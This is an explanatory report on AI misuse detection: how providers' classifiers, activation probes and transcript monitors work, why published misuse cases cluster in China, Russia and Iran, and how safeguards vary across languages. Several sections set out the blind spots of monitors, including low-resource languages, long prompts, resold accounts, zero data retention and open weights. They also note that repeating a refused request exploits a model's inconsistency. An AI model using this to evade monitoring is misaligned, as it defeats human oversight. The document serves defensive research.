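# Why AI misuse detection capacity is concentrated in a few countries

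## What is AI misuse detection, and who can do it?

AI misuse detection means noticing that someone is using an AI system to cause harm, such as fraud, a cyberattack, covert propaganda or work on weapons, and confirming it well enough to act. Most of it happens inside providers, the companies that run AI models as services and can see how customers use them. The best-known providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American, but misuse can hurt people anywhere. Besides software, a provider's detection capacity includes staff, language skills, contacts and legal access, and a provider can have plenty of these for one country and almost none for another.

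Providers use other safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use. The most familiar is a model's refusal to answer. Refusals sometimes fail, so providers also monitor for misuse. *Threat Intelligence*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides that work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

### One case, from first flag to ban

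Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that involved most of these steps. In May 2026 an automatic detector, a system that scores conversations for signs of misuse, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to give the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus new or stronger properties. Such research can lead to better vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous.

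Although the detector had blocked every exchange tied to the request, Anthropic's reviewers kept investigating because of a detail that had little to do with virology. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

Investigators then traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. They linked the accounts behind the platform and banned them, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried its traffic, and passed their findings to other AI companies and to governments. When a provider reports a user or an operation to police or another authority, that report is called a referral. A threat report is a provider's published account of operations it found and stopped. Anthropic included this case in a threat report without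 naming the institutions or countries, and it did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

The operator was back within days of the ban, and Anthropic kept banning accounts as it found them. Such returns are one reason for the "strengthen" step, in which the company uses what investigators learn to improve its detectors. For example, after studying accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic updated its detectors to look for the behaviour that distinguished the highest-risk users.

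AI companies learn of some misuse through their own detection systems and some through tips from outsiders. Anthropic's systems picked up an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-run propaganda desk in the Central African Republic, and the project's reporting also confirmed who was involved. A campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya came to light because OpenAI saw suspicious activity on its own service and told Anthropic. Without these tips, the two African cases might have gone unnoticed for longer.

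People do much of this work. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the team responsible includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They are needed because much misuse looks like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A reviewer who does not know the context, or cannot read the language, has little basis for telling which they are.

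### Three kinds of detector

A text classifier is a model that engineers train to sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic builds one type from written rules about what is allowed. For example, a rule might permit help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with a chemical weapon. A language model uses the rules to generate synthetic examples of harmful and harmless text, and the classifier learns from them. The classifier then checks what users send to an AI model and what the model answers.

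Real conversations do not always resemble the synthetic ones. When Anthropic deployed a classifier for nuclear-weapons content, it flagged some harmless conversations about current events. A second tool, which analysed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

Another kind of detector is a language model that reads transcripts. It can follow a long exchange, or compare many of them, and describe what a user seems to be doing. Anthropic used this method when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The language model summarised activity, then summarised the summaries, and flagged users whose behaviour looked harmful. Human reviewers checked those users before the company acted. However, reading every conversation with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service.

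That estimate comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which studies a method that needs less computation, called a probe. As a language model processes text, it converts each word or piece of a word into long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

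The Google DeepMind team also combined the probe with a language model. The system passes a conversation if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. The language model reads the text only when the score falls in between. In tests on cyber misuse, this combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, and Google has since put probes into Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A detector is dependable on the kinds of text it was trained on but much less so on other kinds, such as text in another language.

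### How good is a detector?

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. If 100 conversations are harmful and the detector flags 90 of them, its recall is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. If 1,000 conversations are harmless and it flags 50, the rate is 5%. An engineer can always raise recall by making the detector more sensitive, but this also raises the false positive rate, so judging a detector requires both numbers.

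Alfano, Stein and colleagues built the Iris Cyber Probe at the company Reflection AI for its model Beam, and presented it in November 2026 in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They tested it on 6,282 recorded sessions in which an AI agent carried out tasks for a user, about half of them from real deployment and most of the rest synthetic. They divided each session into chunks, such as a single request or action. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, against 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. The probe wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. It ran on one extra graphics processor and slowed Beam's output by 0.6% when 64 people were using the service at once.

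An AI judge produced the labels in that test, so the 93.1% measures agreement with the judge. The probe's advantage also did not hold for every kind of traffic. It flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the text monitors flagged even fewer. The text monitors also did better on single requests when Alfano and colleagues allowed only a few false alarms.

Providers can tolerate only a few false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore reports recall, the share of misuse caught, at a fixed limit on false positives. It also points out that misuse is rare in real life but common in the tests that researchers build to study it. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags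 900 harmful conversations and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty is real. If the false positive rate falls to 0.5%, the detector flags 4,995 harmless conversations, and about one flag in seven is real. A person or another system still has to sort the real flags from the false ones.

Sorting is harder in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training AI. Hausa is one, even though it has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. A team that wanted a thousand labelled examples of romance fraud in Hausa would probably have to commission them. It would then need a reviewer who reads Hausa, or a translation good enough for judging gray-zone conversations.

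### Who sees what

Providers, network and device defenders, and victims can all come across AI misuse. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) compares what AI developers can observe with what network and device defenders can, and proposes an international network to pool evidence of misuse.

| Observer | Can observe | Usually cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
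| Provider | Prompts, replies, account records | Whether the plan worked, and whom it hurt |
| Network and device defenders | Suspicious traffic, malicious files, stolen data | Whether the attacker used AI |
| Victims | Lost money, a false story, a hijacked account | Who did it, and with what tools |

A dating fraud that Anthropic stopped in 2026 shows how much these views can differ. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to power more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Users of the apps saw a feed of possible matches, about three-quarters of which were AI. Even the text of a conversation did not reveal the fraud, because it read like ordinary role-play. The scheme was clear only to someone who could look across the accounts and see the studio's other work with Claude.

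AI providers can sometimes see misuse directly. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Within hours of a test firing that apparently failed, the group asked Claude why. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators, by contrast, have usually had to reconstruct what such programmes were doing from recovered hardware and public sources.

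But the provider can see little of what happens to material after it leaves the chat window. The Malaysian platform's operators had dashboards showing millions of views for a senior official's account, and Anthropic could not check the figure. The company relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms to learn what became of a propaganda campaign. A journalist in Kuala Lumpur or Nairobi may know more about a campaign's results than the provider does.

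An outsider, such as a journalist, can send test prompts to a model and count the refusals, but this measures only one safeguard and doesn't show what other customers are doing. Finding actual misuse requires the stored conversations, along with the login and payment records that link accounts. Using a probe also requires access to the machines running the model, because it works on numbers that exist only there. Customers have good reason to want all of this kept private. Governments therefore also depend largely on what a provider chooses or is required to share, and nobody outside the provider can count the cases it missed.

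Each provider also holds only its own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI seldom stay on one platform and may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating studio, for example, used one company's model for conversation and others for images and suggested replies.

### Where the provider cannot look

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Once a developer has released the weights, it can see almost nothing of how the model is used, according to the Paris Peace Forum. In Mali, for instance, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's design work with Claude, but the ban did not affect the finished platform because it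 ran on local models inside the service's own premises. Whoever hosts a model can monitor it, and the makers of the Iris probe have published instructions for two common programs that serve models, but in Mali the host was the intelligence service itself.

Resold access makes it hard for a provider to tell who is using its model. Middlemen sell the use of accounts they have opened or stolen, and everything their customers do appears under the account holder's name. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who opens such a record finds a virologist's grant application mixed in with strangers' work. Some business services also run under zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the content of conversations and reviewers cannot read them later. Part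 of the traffic in the chikungunya case went through such a service.

Reselling also hides where the user is. When the Chinese company Moonshot relayed its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Counting misuse by the apparent location of accounts would have put those customers in the wrong countries.

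## Where do the published misuse cases come from?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed accounts of AI misuse. Between June 2025 and September 2026 they described 64 separate cases, more than half of which appear to come from just three countries, with 20 from China, 10 from Russia and 6 from Iran. These figures partly reflect where people misuse AI, but they also depend on where the companies looked, which cases they could investigate and which ones they chose to publish.

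### What the reports contain

Anthropic's September 2026 report supplies 37 of the cases and OpenAI the other 27. OpenAI described ten in June 2025 and seven more in its October 2025 report. In 2026, it added seven in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, two in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

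In the table below, each operation that a company describes separately counts once. Its origin is the country where the company believes the operators worked or, if they were working abroad, the country they worked for. Language alone does not establish an origin, because a Russian-speaking malware developer, for example, could live in any of several countries.

| Apparent origin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Some of the targets | Some of the languages |
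|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | 9 | 20 | United States, Taiwan, Japan, Philippines, Uyghurs abroad | Chinese, English, Urdu, Arabic |
| Russia | 5 | 5 | 10 | Ukraine, Germany, Moldova, several African countries | Russian, English, French, German, Spanish |
| Iran | 1 | 5 | 6 | Iranians at home and abroad, Israel, United States, United Kingdom | Persian, English, Spanish, Arabic |
| Cambodia | 3 | 0 | 3 | Indonesia, United States, United Kingdom | Chinese, Indonesian, English, Swahili |
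| Bangladesh, France, Kenya, Mali, Philippines, Turkey, United Arab Emirates, Yemen (one each) | 1 | 7 | 8 | Often the operators' own country; also Malaysia and Sudan | Bengali, English, Tagalog mixed with English |
| Several countries at once | 2 | 1 | 3 | Argentina, United States, Iran and the Gulf | Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Persian |
| Not placed | 4 | 10 | 14 | European political parties, AI companies, employers | Russian, French, Korean, Persian |

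A case is a rough unit of counting. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 report puts scam networks from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria under one heading, so they count as one case here. The table leaves out seven Chinese AI companies that Anthropic caught training their own models on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. The harm from this copying was mainly commercial, but including the companies would raise China's total from 20 to 27.

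Fourteen cases have no published country of origin. Anthropic withheld the locations of its five biological cases because naming the scientists or their laboratories could put them in danger. For seven others, the companies give the language of at least one operator but no location. The last two are a network working for an Iranian opposition movement in exile and a scheme to win remote computing jobs with fake CVs. OpenAI thought the job scheme resembled earlier North Korean ones but could not establish where its operators were.

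The United States appears far more often as a target than any other country. At least 12 of OpenAI's 27 cases were aimed partly at Americans or at American political debates.

In the published cases, low-resource languages are mostly those of the victims. A Cambodian scam that OpenAI named "Wrong Number" offered people high pay for trivial tasks, then asked them for deposits. It used Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole, among other languages, but its operators worked in Chinese and relied on ChatGPT to translate in both directions. Every conversation therefore left a Chinese version in OpenAI's records, and investigators also used AI translation. A scammer fluent in Kinyarwanda would not have needed a translator to write to Rwandans, and might never have used ChatGPT so conspicuously.

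### How the companies found them

Most of the case descriptions omit how the company first noticed the misuse. About a dozen cases are attributed to the company's own detectors or investigations, and four to outside tips. Two of those tips led to the propaganda cases in the Central African Republic and Kenya. The other two came from Meta and concerned a Chinese campaign that argued both sides of American political disputes and a Russian campaign. OpenAI found that the Russian campaign had placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a supposed graduate of the University of Bergen, but it found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research archive.

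Three of the four tips therefore concerned campaigns in Africa. The sample is small, but it suggests that the companies depend more on outsiders there.

Where investigators live can matter too. The operators of "Wrong Number" texted a batch of British mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. Another Cambodian scam texted American numbers in bulk and also reached an OpenAI investigator, who then received WhatsApp messages from the scammers. These messages showed how the fraud worked. A newcomer joined what looked like a lively group of investors, but the scammers had written the whole conversation. OpenAI does not claim that either text started an investigation, but an investigator with a phone number in Haiti or Rwanda might have collected similar evidence about victims there.

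### Providers missing from the table

Google and Microsoft also publish threat research, but it does not fit the same table. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) groups the misuse of its Gemini models by the country of the state-backed hackers involved and does not describe separate cases. Microsoft often writes as a defender of networks and devices. In July 2026, for example, it described how attackers had taken over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' phones and laptops. Anthropic saw the same campaign through the attackers' use of Claude.

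The large Chinese providers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are not known to publish anything comparable. Some of what happens on their services has come out by accident, because DeepSeek and Moonshot relayed some of their customers' requests to Claude, which let Anthropic read them. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, used what they thought was Moonshot's model to analyse one person's movements across footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Engineers using DeepSeek were building a case management system for a city police force, including a tool that compared people's movements with police records.

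Other traces come from users who work with several models. A person connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert campaigns against critics of the government. According to OpenAI, the status reports mentioned copies of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen running on the operators' own machines. If much of the world's misuse takes place on Chinese models, the two American companies' reports will leave out most of it, whoever the victims are.

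### From banned accounts to published cases

Providers ban far more accounts than they write about. Anthropic banned 1.45 million between July and December 2025. That figure covers violations of every kind, and one operation can use many accounts, so it cannot be converted into a number of operations. The producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and one pool that Alibaba used to copy Claude had nearly 5,000. But the published cases are clearly a small selection, and Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel finds, not as typical misuse.

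Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger set of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Researchers compared each account with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They found that 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move around inside a network after breaking in. They rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six.

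These 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse that year. Anthropic does not give the total, and it included only the accounts it knew enough about to assess properly. An attacker who asked a few careful questions and left would probably not be among them. Part of the rise in risk could come from a change in which accounts investigators understood well. The study does not break the accounts down by country, so readers cannot tell whether the origins in the threat reports match those of the wider group.

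The count also depends on what companies choose to report on. OpenAI's June 2026 report was about Chinese operations, so both of its cases were Chinese. In October 2025, the company devoted a section to authoritarian governments' abuse of AI, using China as its example. OpenAI called that section a limited snapshot, based on a selection of the accounts it had banned.

Investigators also search where they expect to find misuse. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it calls adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served a weapons programme. Because the review covered only institutions in those states, it could not have found similar research in friendly countries.

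AI companies can more easily name the country behind misuse when someone else has already studied the group, so they have less to go on with a new gang in a country that few researchers follow. In October 2025, OpenAI matched some Chinese-language accounts to hackers whom the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had been following. The evidence included an email address used both to open a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send fraudulent messages. Anthropic also benefited from earlier research when it investigated a surveillance company called S2T. Three years earlier, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found an S2T brochure among leaked Colombian military files, and the product it advertised closely resembled what Anthropic was seeing.

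### Ascertainment bias

Ascertainment bias occurs when recorded cases reflect where people looked as well as where the cases occurred. Epidemiologists face it when a country reports more disease because it tests more people.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 misuse operations. In country A, 50% of operations are flagged, 40% of those flagged are fully investigated, and 20% of those investigated appear in a report. In country B, the rates are 20%, 5% and 10%. On average, 40 operations from country A would appear in reports, compared with one from country B.

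| Stage | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Investigated | 200 | 10 |
| Published | 40 | 1 |

The reports contain 40 cases from Country A and one from the other country, although both have the same amount of misuse. Country A is 2.5 times better at flagging cases, eight times better at investigating them and twice as good at publishing them, and these advantages multiply: 2.5 × 8 × 2 = 40.

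The example also shows why a better detector might change little by itself, since country B mainly lacks people who can work out what a flag means. If its chance of being flagged rose to 0.5, the same as country A's, its expected number of published cases would rise only from 1 to 2.5. If its chance of investigation rose to 0.4 instead, it would expect 8.

When the chance of publication is this low, a lack of published cases is weak evidence that a country has little misuse. If each operation in country B independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being published, there is a 37% chance that none of its 1,000 operations will appear. If country B had 10,000 operations, ten times as many as country A, we would expect the reports to show only ten of them, so country B would still look safer than country A.

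Anyone who knew the real chance of an operation being flagged in each country could correct for it. Dividing 40 by 0.04 and 1 by 0.001 gives 1,000 operations in both countries. But neither company publishes these chances by country, and they are hard even for a provider to measure, because they depend on the operations it never noticed.

### A theft in North Africa

Counting by operation can also hide victims. One of the ten Russian cases involves a group whose methods and targets, according to Anthropic, match those of Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group. The group used AI for much of its work, from registering web addresses for fraudulent emails to rewriting its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among its targets, most in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group was especially interested in military drones.

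One target, a government technology authority in a North African country that Anthropic does not name, did not fit the pattern. The attackers stole credentials for the device the authority's staff use to connect remotely, and used them to take over its central account server. They took its full database of login credentials, more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies.

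A table of cases would list this as one Russian operation aimed mainly at Ukraine and Europe, leaving out the people whose identity records were stolen. Those people cannot learn from the report that they were affected, because it does not name their country. Anthropic had good reasons to study this group, including its apparent links to Russian intelligence and its interest in a war. A local gang that had stolen records only from the North African authority would not have matched any well-known group and might have attracted much less attention.

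### Is misuse really concentrated in a few countries?

The simplest rival explanation is that the reports are right and a few countries do produce most of the misuse. Good evidence supports part of this. The Chinese status reports that OpenAI read described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. OpenAI could check some of these claims. One status report mentioned a false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 that fake obituaries and photographs of a gravestone were spreading online. Outsiders have also documented Cambodia's scam centres well. State programmes and criminal industries of this size would produce many cases even if providers watched every country equally well.

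The United States and India accounted for the largest shares of Claude use in the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, at 21.6% and 7.2%. If misuse followed use, they would probably be at the top of the table, but neither is the apparent origin of any of the 50 cases that have one. People in both countries have probably used AI for frauds or propaganda campaigns worth describing. Some of the gap may come from the companies' focus on foreign governments and organised crime, and some from local police or platforms dealing with domestic cases without a threat report.

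Usage figures are little help for the three countries at the top. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so people there reach it through resellers or VPNs that hide their location. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), one of the Chinese groups in the company's June 2026 report also used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. Nobody can calculate a country's rate of misuse per user without knowing how many users it has.

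The ban on these countries also makes their users easier to catch. Using Claude from an unsupported country already breaks the rules, so Anthropic can demand proof of identity from an account that seems to be in one and ban the user who fails to give it. In two of the biological cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic's biological detector let most of the work through by design, because the same research can lead to painkillers and other medicines. The company banned the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region. Scientists doing identical work in a supported country would not have broken this rule and might have had no reason to hide their location.

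Some countries with a single published case probably have more misuse than that case shows. The Kenyan operator produced fake posts in batches of 50, for politicians and for shops. Anthropic notes that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to manipulate public discussion. If the practice is common and AI makes it cheaper, the published case is unlikely to be the only one. The Philippine case in the table, a marketing firm that flooded Facebook and TikTok with comments praising the president, also looks like one example of an ordinary kind of business.

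China, Russia and Iran probably do run an unusual number of these operations, but the reports probably exaggerate the gap between them and other countries. The size of the exaggeration depends on how likely an operation in each country is to be flagged, investigated and made public, and outsiders do not know those probabilities.

### Who counts the attacks

Government figures have a similar weakness, because they exist only for countries where someone collects them. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total also includes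 attacks that did not.

These figures count attacks by where the victims are, so they can show harm that is missing from a provider's list of where attacks originate. But they exist because Britain and Japan have agencies that gather reports, compare them with earlier months and publish the results. If the same wave of attacks hit a country without such an agency, banks and ministries there might each notice a rise in attacks without anyone combining their reports.

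## Do AI safeguards work less well outside English?

Most research on how safeguards vary by language is about models' refusals and whether automatic judges can recognise unsafe replies, because outsiders can test a model's refusals but not a provider's detectors. Detectors work separately from refusals and may catch a harmful request that the model answered, but they also make errors.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that several studies in 2023 found leading models refused harmful requests much less reliably in low-resource languages than in English. Newer tests have had more mixed results, and some models now refuse less often in English than in any other language tested.

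### A joint test in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of testing two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore's AI safety institute led the work, joined by government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The results first came out in June 2025.

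The languages were English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili (Swahili). The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. The full set of 699 prompts per language covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its rules.

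Some of the prompts were harmless. Human annotators counted a reply as acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone cause harm, so they could accept either a refusal of a harmful request or a proper answer to a harmless one.

One model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. For both models, every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. The models' averages differed by 11.4 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language.

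Jailbreaking results were much worse. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable replies only about half the time. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so a lack of training data cannot fully explain this. In Kiswahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points. One model officially supported many languages and the other listed only English, but the results are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether official support helped.

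English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best-scoring language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

Results in Cantonese looked about as safe as those in English, but the Cantonese test was easier because Canada's team translated only the privacy and intellectual-property prompts. That left out jailbreaking, the category with the worst results in most languages.

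A well-translated prompt can still fail to test what it was meant to. One prompt was meant to check whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators judged replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so helping would have been harmless.

The scores come from a single run in each language, although trial runs in a few languages gave consistent results. Most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Both models date from 2024, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

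### Can a machine judge the replies?

People cannot read millions of replies, so researchers often use another language model to judge them. The joint test compared such a judge with the human annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and at most 5% in the other four languages, including Kiswahili. The judge's reliability therefore did not simply rise with the amount of text available in a language.

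The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often over replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. The judge tended to treat the warning as enough, while the annotator read on and marked the reply unacceptable.

Errors of this size could hide the difference the test was meant to measure. If every disagreement in Japanese had been of this kind, the judge's score would have been almost 19 points too high, which is more than the largest overall gap between English and any other language. Vij and colleagues avoided this problem by using the human verdict in their published rates whenever it differed from the judge's, which a team without Japanese or Telugu readers could not have done.

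### Separating the model from the language

A model might give an unsafe reply in Swahili because its safeguards are weak in every language, because the prompt is hard to handle in any language, or because of something particular to Swahili. A simple failure rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford tried to separate them.

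The researchers wrote each of 315 prompts in ten languages and sent every version ten times to each of 61 model configurations, which produced 1.9 million responses. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as how much randomness it uses in choosing words. The configurations came from only 16 models, in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families.

The method comes from educational testing. A student's chance of answering an exam question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the model is the student, the prompt is the question and a safe response is the correct answer. The formula for the chance of a safe response is:

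P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It is defined as σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so σ(0) is 0.5 and larger numbers give probabilities closer to 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safely the model responds in general | 0.92 |
| δ | How much safer this model is in this language than in English (negative if less safe) | 0 |
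| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | −2 |
| γ | Extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt | 0.3 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language | 0.6 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues found an average θ of 0.92, and the other values here are invented for illustration. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the number in the square brackets is 0.92 − (−2) = 2.92, and σ(2.92) is about 0.95. In the other language, it is 0.92 − (−2 + 0.3 + 0.6) = 2.02, and σ(2.02) is about 0.88. So the same model gives an unsafe response to this prompt about 5% of the time in English and 12% in the other language.

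A large γ suggests that models handle the whole language badly, while a large τ suggests a problem with one prompt, perhaps a bad translation, so the two need different repairs. But the data could often fit either explanation. To set the scale, the researchers picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language and kept τ close to zero for those.

### Models that are less safe in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave more unsafe responses in English than in any other language: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older research.

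The reversal was large in Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones. It mattered much less in DeepSeek, where only about 3% of responses were unsafe.

In the formula, a reversal occurs when δ is large enough to outweigh the extra difficulty of the other language. Grok's configurations without step-by-step reasoning had an average θ of −0.36, which gives an 84% chance of a safe response to the same invented prompt in English. If δ were 1.2 in the other language, the chance there would be 87%, even though the prompt would be harder.

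A model might seem safe in Bengali because it did not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found that only 2.2% of its responses showed incomprehension. After they corrected for it, the unsafe rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in every low-resource language.

The prompts might also have worked best in English because people wrote them in English. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because they found the same reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts. That set also relied on translation, so it cannot rule out this explanation. Better evidence comes from GPT and Grok, which received the same prompts but were weakest in different languages. The wording therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, and nobody has yet shown what does.

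Across the whole dataset, English had the highest rate of unsafe responses. But Grok made up more than a quarter of the configurations and had by far the highest failure rates, so a different mix of models could have given a different ranking of languages.

Language alone was almost useless for predicting whether a response would be safe. Predictions based only on language scored 0.531 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The full formula, which also accounts for the model and the prompt, scored 0.940.

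### What makes a prompt harder in one language?

A model may mishandle a request that is badly translated, so native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in a particular language, although bad translations accounted for some of the most extreme cases.

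The native speakers also looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations but unusually high τ. They saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some referred to things foreign to the language's speakers, such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening or more formal than the English. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

Prompts about theft, property crime and weapons tended to have higher τ than prompts about abstract matters such as discrimination. Low-resource languages still did worst on this measure. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the prompts tested were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

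Models also gave less consistent answers in low-resource languages, refusing a prompt on one attempt and complying on the next. The joint test's single runs are therefore less reliable for those languages. Inconsistency can also help people misuse a model, because they can repeat a request it refused. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

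An automatic judge, GPT-5.2, graded all 1.9 million responses. In a sample of 300, human evaluators agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdicts more than 93% of the time. That is higher than the agreement rate for the judge in the joint test in Japanese or Telugu, though the languages and standards were different. Outside English, however, native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses, and evaluators relied on Google Translate for the rest. The grades are therefore least certain where they matter most, in languages such as Javanese and Swahili.

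### Four African languages, from the inside

Neither test included an African language other than Swahili. Lemofouet and colleagues found that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, August 2026) added evidence on Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its main measure is based on the model's internal workings rather than its replies.

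Like a misuse probe, the method uses the model's activations. Oppong and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They call the result the English refusal direction because earlier research had linked it to refusing. They then did the same subtraction for each African language and calculated how much of the English direction remained in the result.

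In the model Llama, for example, the English direction had a strength of 17.32 on the paper's scale. Harmful Swahili prompts moved the activations 4.73 along it, or 27% as far, which was by far the best result. In nearly all the other combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the English signal remained. For literal translations into Hausa, the figure was about 1% in the model Qwen 2.5 and slightly negative in Llama and Mistral, meaning that harmful prompts moved the activations slightly in the opposite direction.

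The team expected local expression to matter, so native speakers also rewrote each prompt to sound natural in their own culture while keeping its harmful intent. Inside the models, this version looked almost identical to the literal translation, which had already lost most of the signal found in English.

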